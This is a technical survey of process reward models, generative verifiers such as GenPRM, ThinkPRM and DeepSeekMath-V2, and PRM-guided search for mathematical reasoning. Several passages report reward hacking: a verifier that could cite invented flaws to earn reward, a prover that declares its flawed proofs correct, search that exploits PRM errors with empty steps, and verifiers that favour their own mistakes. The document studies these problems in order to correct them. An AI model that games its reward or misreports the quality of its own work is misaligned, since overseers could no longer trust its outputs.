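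Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They report that the reinforcement learning stage produced an average gain of 15.1% on several reasoning benchmarks. Outcome rewards alone would have produced some of that gain, so the figure doesn't show how much the step scores added. The finished model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version tuned by Qwen's own developers, on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data.

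*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. That paper instead trains its implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts.

### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue that an implicit PRM leaves the link between a single step and the final answer unclear. Their model predicts $h_t$, the probability that a solution first enters a "wrong state" at step $t$, given that it hasn't done so before. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The chance of having avoided one so far is

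$$S_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t),$$

and the reward for a step is

$$r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1-h_t).$$

This is potential-based shaping with $\log S_t$ as the potential. A step with a 2% chance of being the fatal step gets a reward of −0.02, and one with an 80% chance gets −1.61. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total reward.

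The method still uses step labels. For solutions with wrong answers, training also raises the probability that the model gives to the labelled first error, and those labels come from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. For solutions with right answers, training pushes every $h_t$ toward 0, even for incorrect steps. The shaping guarantee is also of limited use if training doesn't include a checker, because the total reward is then $\log S_k$, the model's own score for the finished solution.

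Zhang, Shan and colleagues retrained several rival reward models on the same data. The first column below shows accuracy on MATH when choosing among 128 solutions with reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The second shows results for beam search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 initial samples.

| Reward model | Choosing among 128 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 49.2 | 60.7 |
| PRM trained on step labels | 54.6 | 60.1 |
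| Implicit PRM | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| Conditional reward model | 56.6 | 64.1 |

The implicit PRM did reasonably well on finished solutions here and worst in beam search, where it had to score partial solutions. It also trailed the ORM in nearly all the other beam-search tests. This is consistent with the objection that it is never trained to fit the score of a partial solution, although the researchers who reported these results were promoting another method.

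### Step rewards inside GRPO

GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole solution, but it may already reward steps separately. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this for solutions that begin with exactly the same tokens. In the earlier pencil problem example, the five solutions that began with 3 × 8 = 24 had an average reward of 0.4, while the whole group had an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives the shared line an advantage of +1.73 in two of these solutions and −0.58 in the other three, for a total of about +1.7. Giving the line its own advantage of $(0.4-0.25)/0.433 \approx +0.35$ in all five solutions has the same total effect.

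The average of 0.4 is a rollout estimate of the value after that line. So wherever solutions overlap, GRPO incidentally produces the same kind of estimate that VinePPO computes by design. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for all tokens. The original GRPO doesn't weight tokens equally, because it averages within each solution first.

Sullivan and Koller checked how often solutions overlap when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With six solutions per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained solutions with a shared beginning, and with 36 per group, every group did. A single shared token counts as a shared beginning, so the proportion of tokens inside shared beginnings is more informative. It rose steeply during training as the policy's solutions became more alike. Solutions that express the same idea in different words still don't count as overlapping.

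They also consider it a flaw that GRPO gives more weight to a beginning that several solutions share. Suppose six solutions earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share a beginning. Those three average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes their beginning less likely even though the best solution starts with it, and this update has three times the weight of one for an unshared beginning. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the update for each token by the number of solutions that share it. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 53.9% to 57.4% in one setting and from 48.4% to 55.8% in another. With a weaker Llama model, the average rose by 1.6 points in one setting and fell by 0.2 in the other.

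GRPO's weighting is correct, however, for estimating the policy's average reward, because beginnings that the policy writes often should count more in that estimate. λ-GRPO makes the estimate somewhat less accurate in order to preserve rare successes, which may be worthwhile for small groups.

### Lucky steps

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step-level advantages as a way of reducing variance, and most of the evidence above fits that description. They can still affect the final result, because training always stops at some point, and a policy that learns faster may by then solve problems that a slower one doesn't. Setlur and colleagues took problems that their fine-tuned model had failed in all of 256 attempts. After training with a PAV, the policy solved many more of them with 16 or 32 attempts than the policy trained on outcomes did. But if neither the policy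 nor the prover ever succeeds on a problem, every value is 0, so no step counts as progress.

Shaping is guaranteed not to change the goal, so it also keeps the goal's faults. In the pencil solution with two false lines, the second line would still earn its +0.9, and more rollouts or a better critic would only confirm that number. The penalty on the first line will teach a policy to avoid this particular detour. But a false line that never lowers the chance of a right answer receives no penalty, and a policy that abandons its reasoning and guesses correctly is rewarded for the guess. Penalising such steps requires a person or a system to judge whether they are true.

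## Verifiers that reason before they score, and steps that rules can check

A PRM that scores a step in one pass uses the same amount of computation however hard the step is, and it gives no reason for its score. A generative verifier first writes out a check of the step and then gives a verdict. It uses chain of thought, which had already helped policies solve problems, to grade steps. Zheng and colleagues call the two stages "think" and "judge".

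### Two designs for a step verifier

If $v_t$ is the written check of step $t$, a generative verifier's score is

$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t, v_1, \dots, v_t),$$

the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes" after its own check. Without the checks, the same formula describes a PRM that answers at once. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both versions with the same prompt, and only one of them writes a rationale before each verdict.

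| | One-pass PRM | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Problem and steps | Problem and steps |
| Output | One score per step | A written check, then a verdict, for each step |
| Training data | Labelled steps | Written checks with verdicts that match the labels |
| Cost per solution | One pass over the text | Often thousands of generated tokens |

A generative verifier can also check the same step several times and average the verdicts, but the compute required rises quickly. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts $N(1+M)$ long generations for $N$ solutions with $M$ checks each. Sixteen solutions with four checks each take 80 generations, while a one-pass PRM needs the 16 solutions and 16 quick passes. The other 64 generations could have been used to sample more solutions, so a fair comparison has to hold total compute equal.

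### GenPRM

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that analyses each step in words, then writes and runs a short Python program to test it before giving a verdict. For the pencil problem, such a program would print 24 for 3 × 8, which contradicts the first line.

The labels start from rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 rollouts per step on the hardest problems and 32 on the easiest, since a correct step on a hard problem can easily look wrong. They then divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it, and labelled the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. Here are the labels for the four-step solution from the section on rollouts, if the success rate at the start was 0.75:

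| Step | Is it correct? | Success rate after it | Ratio | Hard label | GenPRM's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 0.125 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio places the error at the right step, but it would still pass a wrong step that lowers the policy's success rate by less than a fifth. A threshold of 1 worked worse than 0.8, presumably because sampling noise often makes the estimated success rate dip after a correct step.

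QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote the analysis and the code for the training examples. The researchers also had a language model judge the steps and discarded a whole solution if any verdict disagreed with the rollout labels. This removed about half the solutions and left 23,000.

The main test was ProcessBench, in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution. A verifier gets a high F1 score only if it both finds errors and accepts correct solutions.

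| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| One-pass PRM, 7B, trained on GenPRM's labels | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one pass | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one pass | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, average of eight checks | 80.5 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as a judge | 83.7 |

The one-pass PRM in the first row was trained on the same data as GenPRM, so the 15-point gap between them is the best evidence that writing out a check helps. Most of the benefit came from the analysis in words, since a version trained without code reached 78.8 with eight checks, 1.7 points below the full system. QwQ-32B's own score suggests that much of GenPRM's ability comes from QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training examples.

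GenPRM-7B beats a PRM ten times its size only when it writes eight checks, so the two aren't compared at equal compute. The paper's closest equivalent to an equal-compute comparison is a plot of accuracy against tokens used on problems from the AMC 2023 competition. Generating more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better at small token budgets, while adding more GenPRM checks brought bigger gains at large ones. The plot also includes the one-pass version, but Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about it.

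### ThinkPRM and the number of step labels

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025) needed far fewer labels. They had an earlier version of QwQ-32B check solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if every verdict matched the human label and the text was reasonably short. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which used about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on these checks to produce ThinkPRM. A one-pass PRM with the same base model used all 712,000 labels.

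So few labels were enough because reasoning models can already find many errors. Fine-tuning reduced the share of attempts in which the smallest model gave no usable verdict from more than half to about 2%. Untuned models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or solved the problem instead of checking the solution. The 14-billion-parameter model's F1 for yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions to olympiad problems rose from 72.8 to 87.3 after fine-tuning. Prompting the untuned model to look for the first bad step raised its F1 to 77.7, so a better prompt could provide part of the gain. These scores aren't comparable with GenPRM's because they are for verdicts on whole solutions.

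When the verifier guided a beam search, the smallest ThinkPRM beat its one-pass counterpart by about 5 points on 100 MATH problems. ThinkPRM also did at least as well as the one-pass PRM at choosing among finished solutions. But it typically generated 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, while the one-pass PRM generated none. The paper's test at equal token budgets compared ThinkPRM with an untuned judge, and ThinkPRM won by 7.2 points. ThinkPRM needs fewer labels, but it is still unclear whether it makes better use of compute than a one-pass PRM.

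The few step labels mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered the checks only by whether the final verdict was right, they got 128,000 checks instead of 65,000 but a worse verifier. Fan and colleagues, however, rewarded only the verdict on the whole solution, and their verifier got better at finding wrong steps. The training method may explain the difference. Khalifa and colleagues trained their verifier to imitate every check it was given, including those that were right by luck, while Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which favours the kinds of check that are right most often.

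Generative verifiers produce scores that cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank several good solutions. ThinkPRM is also more likely to reject a step if it has already called an earlier one wrong. And a verifier's verdict doesn't always follow from its analysis. In an example from the ThinkPRM paper, an untuned model lists several gaps in a geometry solution and calls the reasoning rushed, but still accepts the solution.

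### DeepSeekMath-V2

The opposite failure is a correct verdict with invented reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system for writing and grading proofs that DeepSeek released ten months after R1. An answer checker can't grade a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. The researchers also found that models trained on final answers often declared obviously flawed proofs valid.

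Their verifier lists the problems in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. They collected 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of a language model's proofs of them. If the mathematician's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided its output follows the required format.

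A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and describing flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written criticisms, and used those grades to train a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score supported by invented flaws earned little. The meta-verifier's average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Those grades may overstate the improvement, because the verifier was trained to raise them.

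The researchers then trained a prover, the policy that writes the proofs. It had a habit of declaring its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. They therefore required it to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score, and $m$ is the grade for the written self-assessment. The table gives the reward when $m = 1$.

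| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that reports that its proof failed receives a reward of 0.24, compared with zero if it claims the proof succeeded. A better proof still receives more, so the prover maximizes its reward by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

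As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. To label these automatically, Shao and colleagues had the verifier check each new proof many times and the meta-verifier confirm or reject each reported problem. A proof got the lowest score for which the meta-verifier confirmed enough criticisms, or a 1 if no check found a real problem. This procedure replaced human labellers entirely in the last two rounds of training.

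For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 checks of each, or 4,096 checks per problem. It then used the criticisms in those checks to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The team's experts graded the results.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
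| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 of 120 points |

Both olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. DeepSeek also reports beating GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but that result is weaker evidence because the grader was DeepSeek's own verifier, which the prover had been trained to score well on. The paper doesn't test a prover rewarded for the proof alone, so we can't tell how much the self-assessment contributed.

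DeepSeekMath-V2 has features of both process and outcome rewards. Its reward is a single score for the whole solution, which makes it an outcome reward by the usual definition. But the verifier bases that score on the reasoning, so the pencil solution with two false lines would lose marks despite its correct answer. This penalizes trace errors but doesn't solve credit assignment, because the researchers trained with GRPO, which gives a proof's sound and flawed steps the same credit.

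A judgement of the reasoning can also supplement an answer checker. *PRIME* (2026), which introduces a benchmark unrelated to the training method of that name, tests this by rewarding consistent reasoning as well as the right answer. This raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter policy's from 43.2% to 47.1%. Both policies learned from the judgements of a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters.

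### Steps that a program can check

When fixed rules prescribe the steps of a task, a program can check those steps without a learned verifier, but most reasoning has no such rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) proposes "verifiable process reward models" for structured reasoning. Suppose an office decides claims by working through fixed questions, where each answer determines the next question. A program can check whether a language model asked the right questions in order and drew the prescribed conclusion. Like an answer checker, the program is hard to game. But it can't detect that the model misread the claimant's letter unless someone has recorded the correct answer to each question.

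Programs can also produce training labels for a PRM that will later judge ordinary text. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used puzzles and transport tasks written in a formal planning language. For every move, a planning program that always finds a shortest solution determined which of five rewards it deserved:

| Reward | Type of move | Example |
|---|---|---|
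| 0 | Breaks the rules | Putting a large disc on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi |
| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck |
| 0.5 | Has to be undone | Carrying a parcel away from where it is needed |
| 0.75 | Allowed, but not on any shortest route | Taking a detour |
| 1 | On a shortest route | Taking the direct road |

This gave the researchers 984,974 labelled steps without human labellers or rollouts. The program determines each move's type exactly, but the researchers chose the five numbers, which mix correctness with usefulness.

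The puzzle steps come from sentence templates and don't read like real reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli added them to existing training sets. On ProcessBench, this raised a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data from 30.4 to 44.0 and one trained on PRM800K from 60.6 to 62.9. The strongest PRM they tried, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.6. The paper's headline gain of 13.4% is an average of relative improvements and comes mostly from the weak Math-Shepherd model. On a type of puzzle left out of training, the strongest PRM rose from 17.3 to 90.3. Pisano and Navigli also report gains in subjects such as physics and medicine. Exact labels from puzzles seem to help most in areas where a PRM has had little or poor training.

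A third use of programs is to check the steps of an ordinary solution after translating them into formal language. In Zhou and Zhang (2025), *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, a language model rewrites a solution as a list of formal statements and records which earlier statements each one depends on, usually four or fewer. A second language model then checks each conclusion against the statements it depends on. It can call SymPy, a program for algebra, and Z3, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once.

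Such a check tests whether a step follows from its premises. It would reject 3 × 8 = 26 but accept 26 − 6 = 20 on the next line. Zhou and Zhang tested the method on four policies' solutions to 500 MATH problems. Its accuracy in judging whether a solution contained an error was 92% to 96%, compared with 88% to 91% for a language model without the tools. The method needed no training and averaged 74.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM.

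SymPy and Z3 rarely make mistakes, but the language model can mistranslate a step or call the wrong tool, so the verdict isn't a formal guarantee. Zhou and Zhang also tried translating whole solutions for Coq, a proof assistant that accepts only complete formal proofs. That approach judged at most 7% of solutions correctly, presumably because most of the translations failed.

A policy can avoid this translation by writing its proof in a formal language from the start. Lean, another proof assistant, then checks every step, and a proof that compiles is certain to be valid for the problem as formally stated. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system of this kind, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal checking can therefore work for very hard mathematics, but someone still has to state the problem correctly in the formal language,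 which is impractical for most questions outside mathematics and programming.

### Do verifiers share the policy's blind spots?

A verifier built on the same model as the policy, or a close relative, may have learned the same misconceptions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

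*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds a similar bias within model families. Verifiers tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family, and an outside verifier helped less the more similar it was to the policy. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions, which the study links to the checking they already do while solving.

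A verifier's ability to catch errors can depend on how strong the policy is, as well as on whether the two models belong to the same family. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly everything, regardless of which model wrote it. All three models tested found a weaker model's errors easier to spot than a stronger one's.

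These findings matter for any system that relies on repeated checks. If a flaw has a 50% chance of escaping each check and the checks are independent, its chance of escaping all 64 is 1 in $2^{64}$. But all 64 checks will miss the flaw if the verifier lacks the concept needed to recognise it. DeepSeek's automatic labelling would then record the proof as correct, and the next verifier would be trained on that error.

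Still, a model can catch some of its own errors. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a verifier with the same weights as the policy has advantages over it, because the verifier can compare several conflicting attempts, focus on one claim at a time, and look up a source or redo a calculation to settle it. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports this view, since a single model wrote and checked the competition proofs, and human experts judged most of the selected proofs fully correct. That evidence covers 24 problems in competition mathematics, where models have had a great deal of training. In other domains, developers have good reason to use a verifier from another model family, or to have a program run the parts of the check it can handle.

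## Do step scores pick better answers?

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among solutions that a fixed policy has generated for a new problem. Majority voting can also do this without a reward model, and an ORM can do it without step labels. A PRM is therefore worth using here only if it picks correct answers more often than both. Several studies from 2025 found little or no gain over voting, although Zheng and colleagues write in their survey that choosing with PRM scores "consistently improves final performance".

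### Three rules for choosing

Majority voting returns the most common answer, best-of-N the answer of the highest-scoring solution, and weighted voting the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. These rules can disagree. Here a policy has written five solutions to one problem:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
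| 18 | 0.9, 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Majority voting picks 12, while best-of-N and weighted voting pick 18. If the lower-scoring solution for 18 had scored 0.2 instead of 0.5, weighted voting would have picked 12, by 1.2 to 1.1. Best-of-N would still have picked 18, because it uses only the highest-scoring solution.

Voting picks the policy's most common answer, so extra samples don't help on a problem where the policy usually makes the same mistake. Best-of-N can still pick the correct answer there, but a single overrated wrong solution can make it fail. Weighted voting reduces that risk, but it behaves like plain voting when the scores are close together. For example, if every score lies between 0.85 and 0.95, an answer reached by three solutions always beats one reached by two.

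*Majority of the Bests* (2025) proposes another compromise, which is to draw many random subsets of the solutions, take the highest-scoring solution from each and choose the most common answer among them. With subsets of two, seven of the ten pairs in the example contain an 18, so 18 wins. If only the solution with 0.9 had answered 18, that answer would have appeared in four of the ten pairs and lost.

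### PRM scores against plain voting

The PRM of Lightman and colleagues beat majority voting by 8.6 points on MATH, but later tests with stronger policies show much smaller leads. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared selection rules on 500 MATH problems with two open PRMs. These are some of their results:

| Rule | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
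| Majority voting | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Best-of-N by lowest step score | 83.0 | 87.4 |
| Best-of-N by average step score | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Weighted voting by last step score | 87.0 | 87.6 |

The best result with either PRM beats voting by 0.2 points, or one problem. With the Skywork PRM, best-of-N was clearly worse than plain voting, which ignores the scores. However, the accuracy of plain voting differs between the two columns even though it doesn't use a PRM, probably because the PRMs had already guided the search that produced the solutions. If so, the table shows only that using their scores again to choose the final answer didn't help further.

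In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) sampled eight independent solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and scored them with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. At least one of the eight was right for 79.8% of problems. Voting found the right answer for 71.4%, and choosing the solution with the highest last-step score found it for 72.7%. The PRM's 1.3-point gain over voting is statistically significant, but perfect selection would have gained 8.4 points.

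### Beam search and lookahead

A PRM can do more than rank finished solutions, because it can stop a bad one early. In the beam search of Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a budget of 16 and a width of 4 would work like this:

1. The policy writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best 4.
3. The policy writes 4 possible next steps for each, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
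4. The program repeats the scoring and the writing until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
5. Weighted voting picks an answer from the finished solutions.

Lookahead search is meant to make the scores in the second stage more accurate. The policy extends each candidate step by up to $k$ further steps, always choosing the most likely token, and the PRM's score at the end of this extension is used to judge the candidate. Each candidate then uses $k+1$ times as much of the budget, so with $k=3$, a budget of 64 covers only 16 candidates.

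Snell and colleagues tested these methods on the same 500 MATH problems, with Google's PaLM 2-S* as the policy and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Their baseline was weighted voting, which they call best-of-N. Beam search did much better than the baseline at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead generally did worst at a given budget.

The averages hide a strong effect of difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts:

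| Difficulty for the policy | Beam search compared with weighted voting |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Accuracy falls as the budget grows, while voting's doesn't |
| Next two groups | Beam search is consistently better |
| Hardest group | Neither method makes much progress |

Guidance along the way helps on moderately hard problems because the policy seldom writes a whole correct solution by itself. On the hardest problems, the policy may not produce any good steps for the PRM to select.

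A system that used the best method for each level of difficulty could nearly match weighted voting over 64 solutions with a budget of only 16, but it would first have to know how hard each problem is. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem, 32 times the budget of 64 that the method was supposed to reduce. They used either the known answers or the PRM's average score, and left the compute for this step out of the comparison. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

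### How search exploits a PRM

Accuracy falls on easy problems because of over-optimisation, in which a search finds text that the PRM scores too highly. Snell and colleagues saw some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content and others that were only one or two steps long. They suggest that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. This would also explain why lookahead, the most powerful search they tried, did worst.

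Over-optimisation can happen even if the PRM has no systematic fault. If several equally good steps have scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will usually belong to a step with a lucky error. On average, that score will be too high by about 1.0 standard deviation of the error with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.8 with 256. Beam search can select a candidate because of a lucky error at every step, while best-of-N can do so only once per problem.

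Better scores reduce the damage. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran the same beam search with two kinds of score, one from a PRM and one from perplexity, which measures how unlikely the policy finds its own text. With perplexity, a beam width of four lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9, and left a Qwen model's unchanged. With the PRM, all three improved:

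| Policy | Before | With a PRM and a width of four |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% |

The weakest policy gained the most. A beam width of four is a small search, so these results agree with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search does best on a small compute budget.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right, changes as the search gets wider. On GSM8K, a PRM-guided search that returned one solution had over 20 points more coverage than one ordinary sample. With 32 solutions each, the search was about 5 points behind ordinary sampling on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH.

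The search also used more compute, since the policy generated eight candidates for every step the search kept. But coverage puts beam search at a disadvantage, because the surviving solutions often share their early steps and so tend to fail together, whereas independent samples are more varied. High coverage also helps a user only if there is a way to pick out the right solution. Yu and colleagues therefore show that PRMs discard good partial solutions, but not that ordinary sampling would have given better final answers.

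In one study of searches guided by a value model trained on outcomes, 77% to 89% of the failed searches had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. In the rest, the policy failed at some step to produce any such partial solution. Wider searches produced more good candidates, but the value model was hardly better at keeping one of them.

In Yu and colleagues' tests with 32 solutions, PRM-guided search trailed by 37.8 points on the hardest MATH problems and 11.6 on the easiest. This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps on harder problems, but the two studies grouped problems and measured results differently. Yu and colleagues used MATH's own difficulty ratings, while Snell and colleagues grouped problems by the policy's success rate and scored the answer the system finally chose.

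Cinquin and colleagues' results suggest that PRM-guided search doesn't beat best-of-N mainly because the early scores are unreliable. The correlation between a PRM score and a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Their best beam search got 71.9% of problems right and Monte Carlo tree search got 71.2%, compared with 72.7% for best-of-N. These differences aren't significant, but the searches generated far more tokens. Relying more on the PRM, by keeping the top-scoring of 20 candidates at each step instead of 6, didn't help either. Accuracy was 71.2% with 20 candidates and 71.6% with 6.

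### A PRM that suits the policy

A PRM learns from solutions by particular policies, and its scores are less reliable for solutions that look different from those. Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4. Even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors on PaLM 2's solutions, so they trained a new one on PaLM 2 rollouts.

Most developers would rather download a PRM than train one for each policy. Liu, Gao and colleagues tested this approach by pairing seven open PRMs with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved steadily with more compute, but those guided by Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. When a PRM suited the policy badly, using it only to score finished solutions was usually safer.

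The best method also depended on the policy's size. The researchers tried beam search, best-of-N, and a search that splits the budget among independent subtrees to keep solutions varied.

| Policy | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | Separate subtrees | Separate subtrees | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

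A problem is "easy" here if the policy solves it in at least half of its attempts, and "hard" if it solves it in at most a tenth. Liu, Gao and colleagues used these fixed limits because groups of equal size didn't suit strong policies. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, solved 76% of the problems in more than 80% of its attempts at each.

When they used the best method in each case, the gains over voting on the 500 MATH problems were large for small policies:

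| Policy | One answer | Majority voting | Best PRM method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The PRM improved on voting by 29 points for the smallest policy and by under 5 for the largest. Part of the benefit for small policies comes from the PRM's own mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter PRM and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Someone who can run the larger PRM could also run the 72-billion-parameter policy, but the small policy with the large PRM did better than that policy with voting, which reached only 87.2%.

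The paper's title refers to a policy with 1 billion parameters that scored 72.2% with a budget of 512, four problems ahead of Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 71.4% with a single answer per problem. On the harder AIME 2024, the small policy scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B with a PRM-guided search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets, so small policies still gain a lot from a good PRM.

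The choice of PRM also affects solution length. At the same nominal budget, searches with an RLHFlow PRM trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens used nearly twice as many tokens as searches with another RLHFlow PRM, whose training solutions averaged 237. Comparisons that count only solutions can therefore hide a nearly twofold difference in compute.

### Outside mathematics

Most of the evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics, where step labels are easiest to get. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared one-pass and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs across 14 subjects, including law, health and physics. The reward models in each comparison were trained from the same language model. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and a 70-billion-parameter language model labelled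 the steps.

On mathematics with PRM800K's human labels, Lee and colleagues reproduced the familiar result that a one-pass PRM beats a one-pass ORM at best-of-N. The smaller ORM did worse than voting. Both generative versions beat the one-pass versions, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Across the 14 subjects, however, the one-pass PRM had no advantage over the one-pass ORM. The generative ORM was the best of the four, and the generative PRM was the weakest. These 14-subject results held on average over five policies and when they changed the language model behind the reward models.

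Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the length of the solutions. If a PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score, one wrongly rejected step is enough to reject a sound solution. A PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will reject about 10% of sound solutions with 5 steps and 64% of those with 50. Lee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how errors at different steps are related, that a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The corresponding error of an ORM stays below a fixed limit, but that limit depends on an assumption about the variance of the ORM's errors, and long solutions may well be harder for an ORM to judge too.

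The measurements support this explanation for the generative PRM. Its gain over voting was smaller in subjects with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was −0.06 for the one-pass PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's correlation is convincing.

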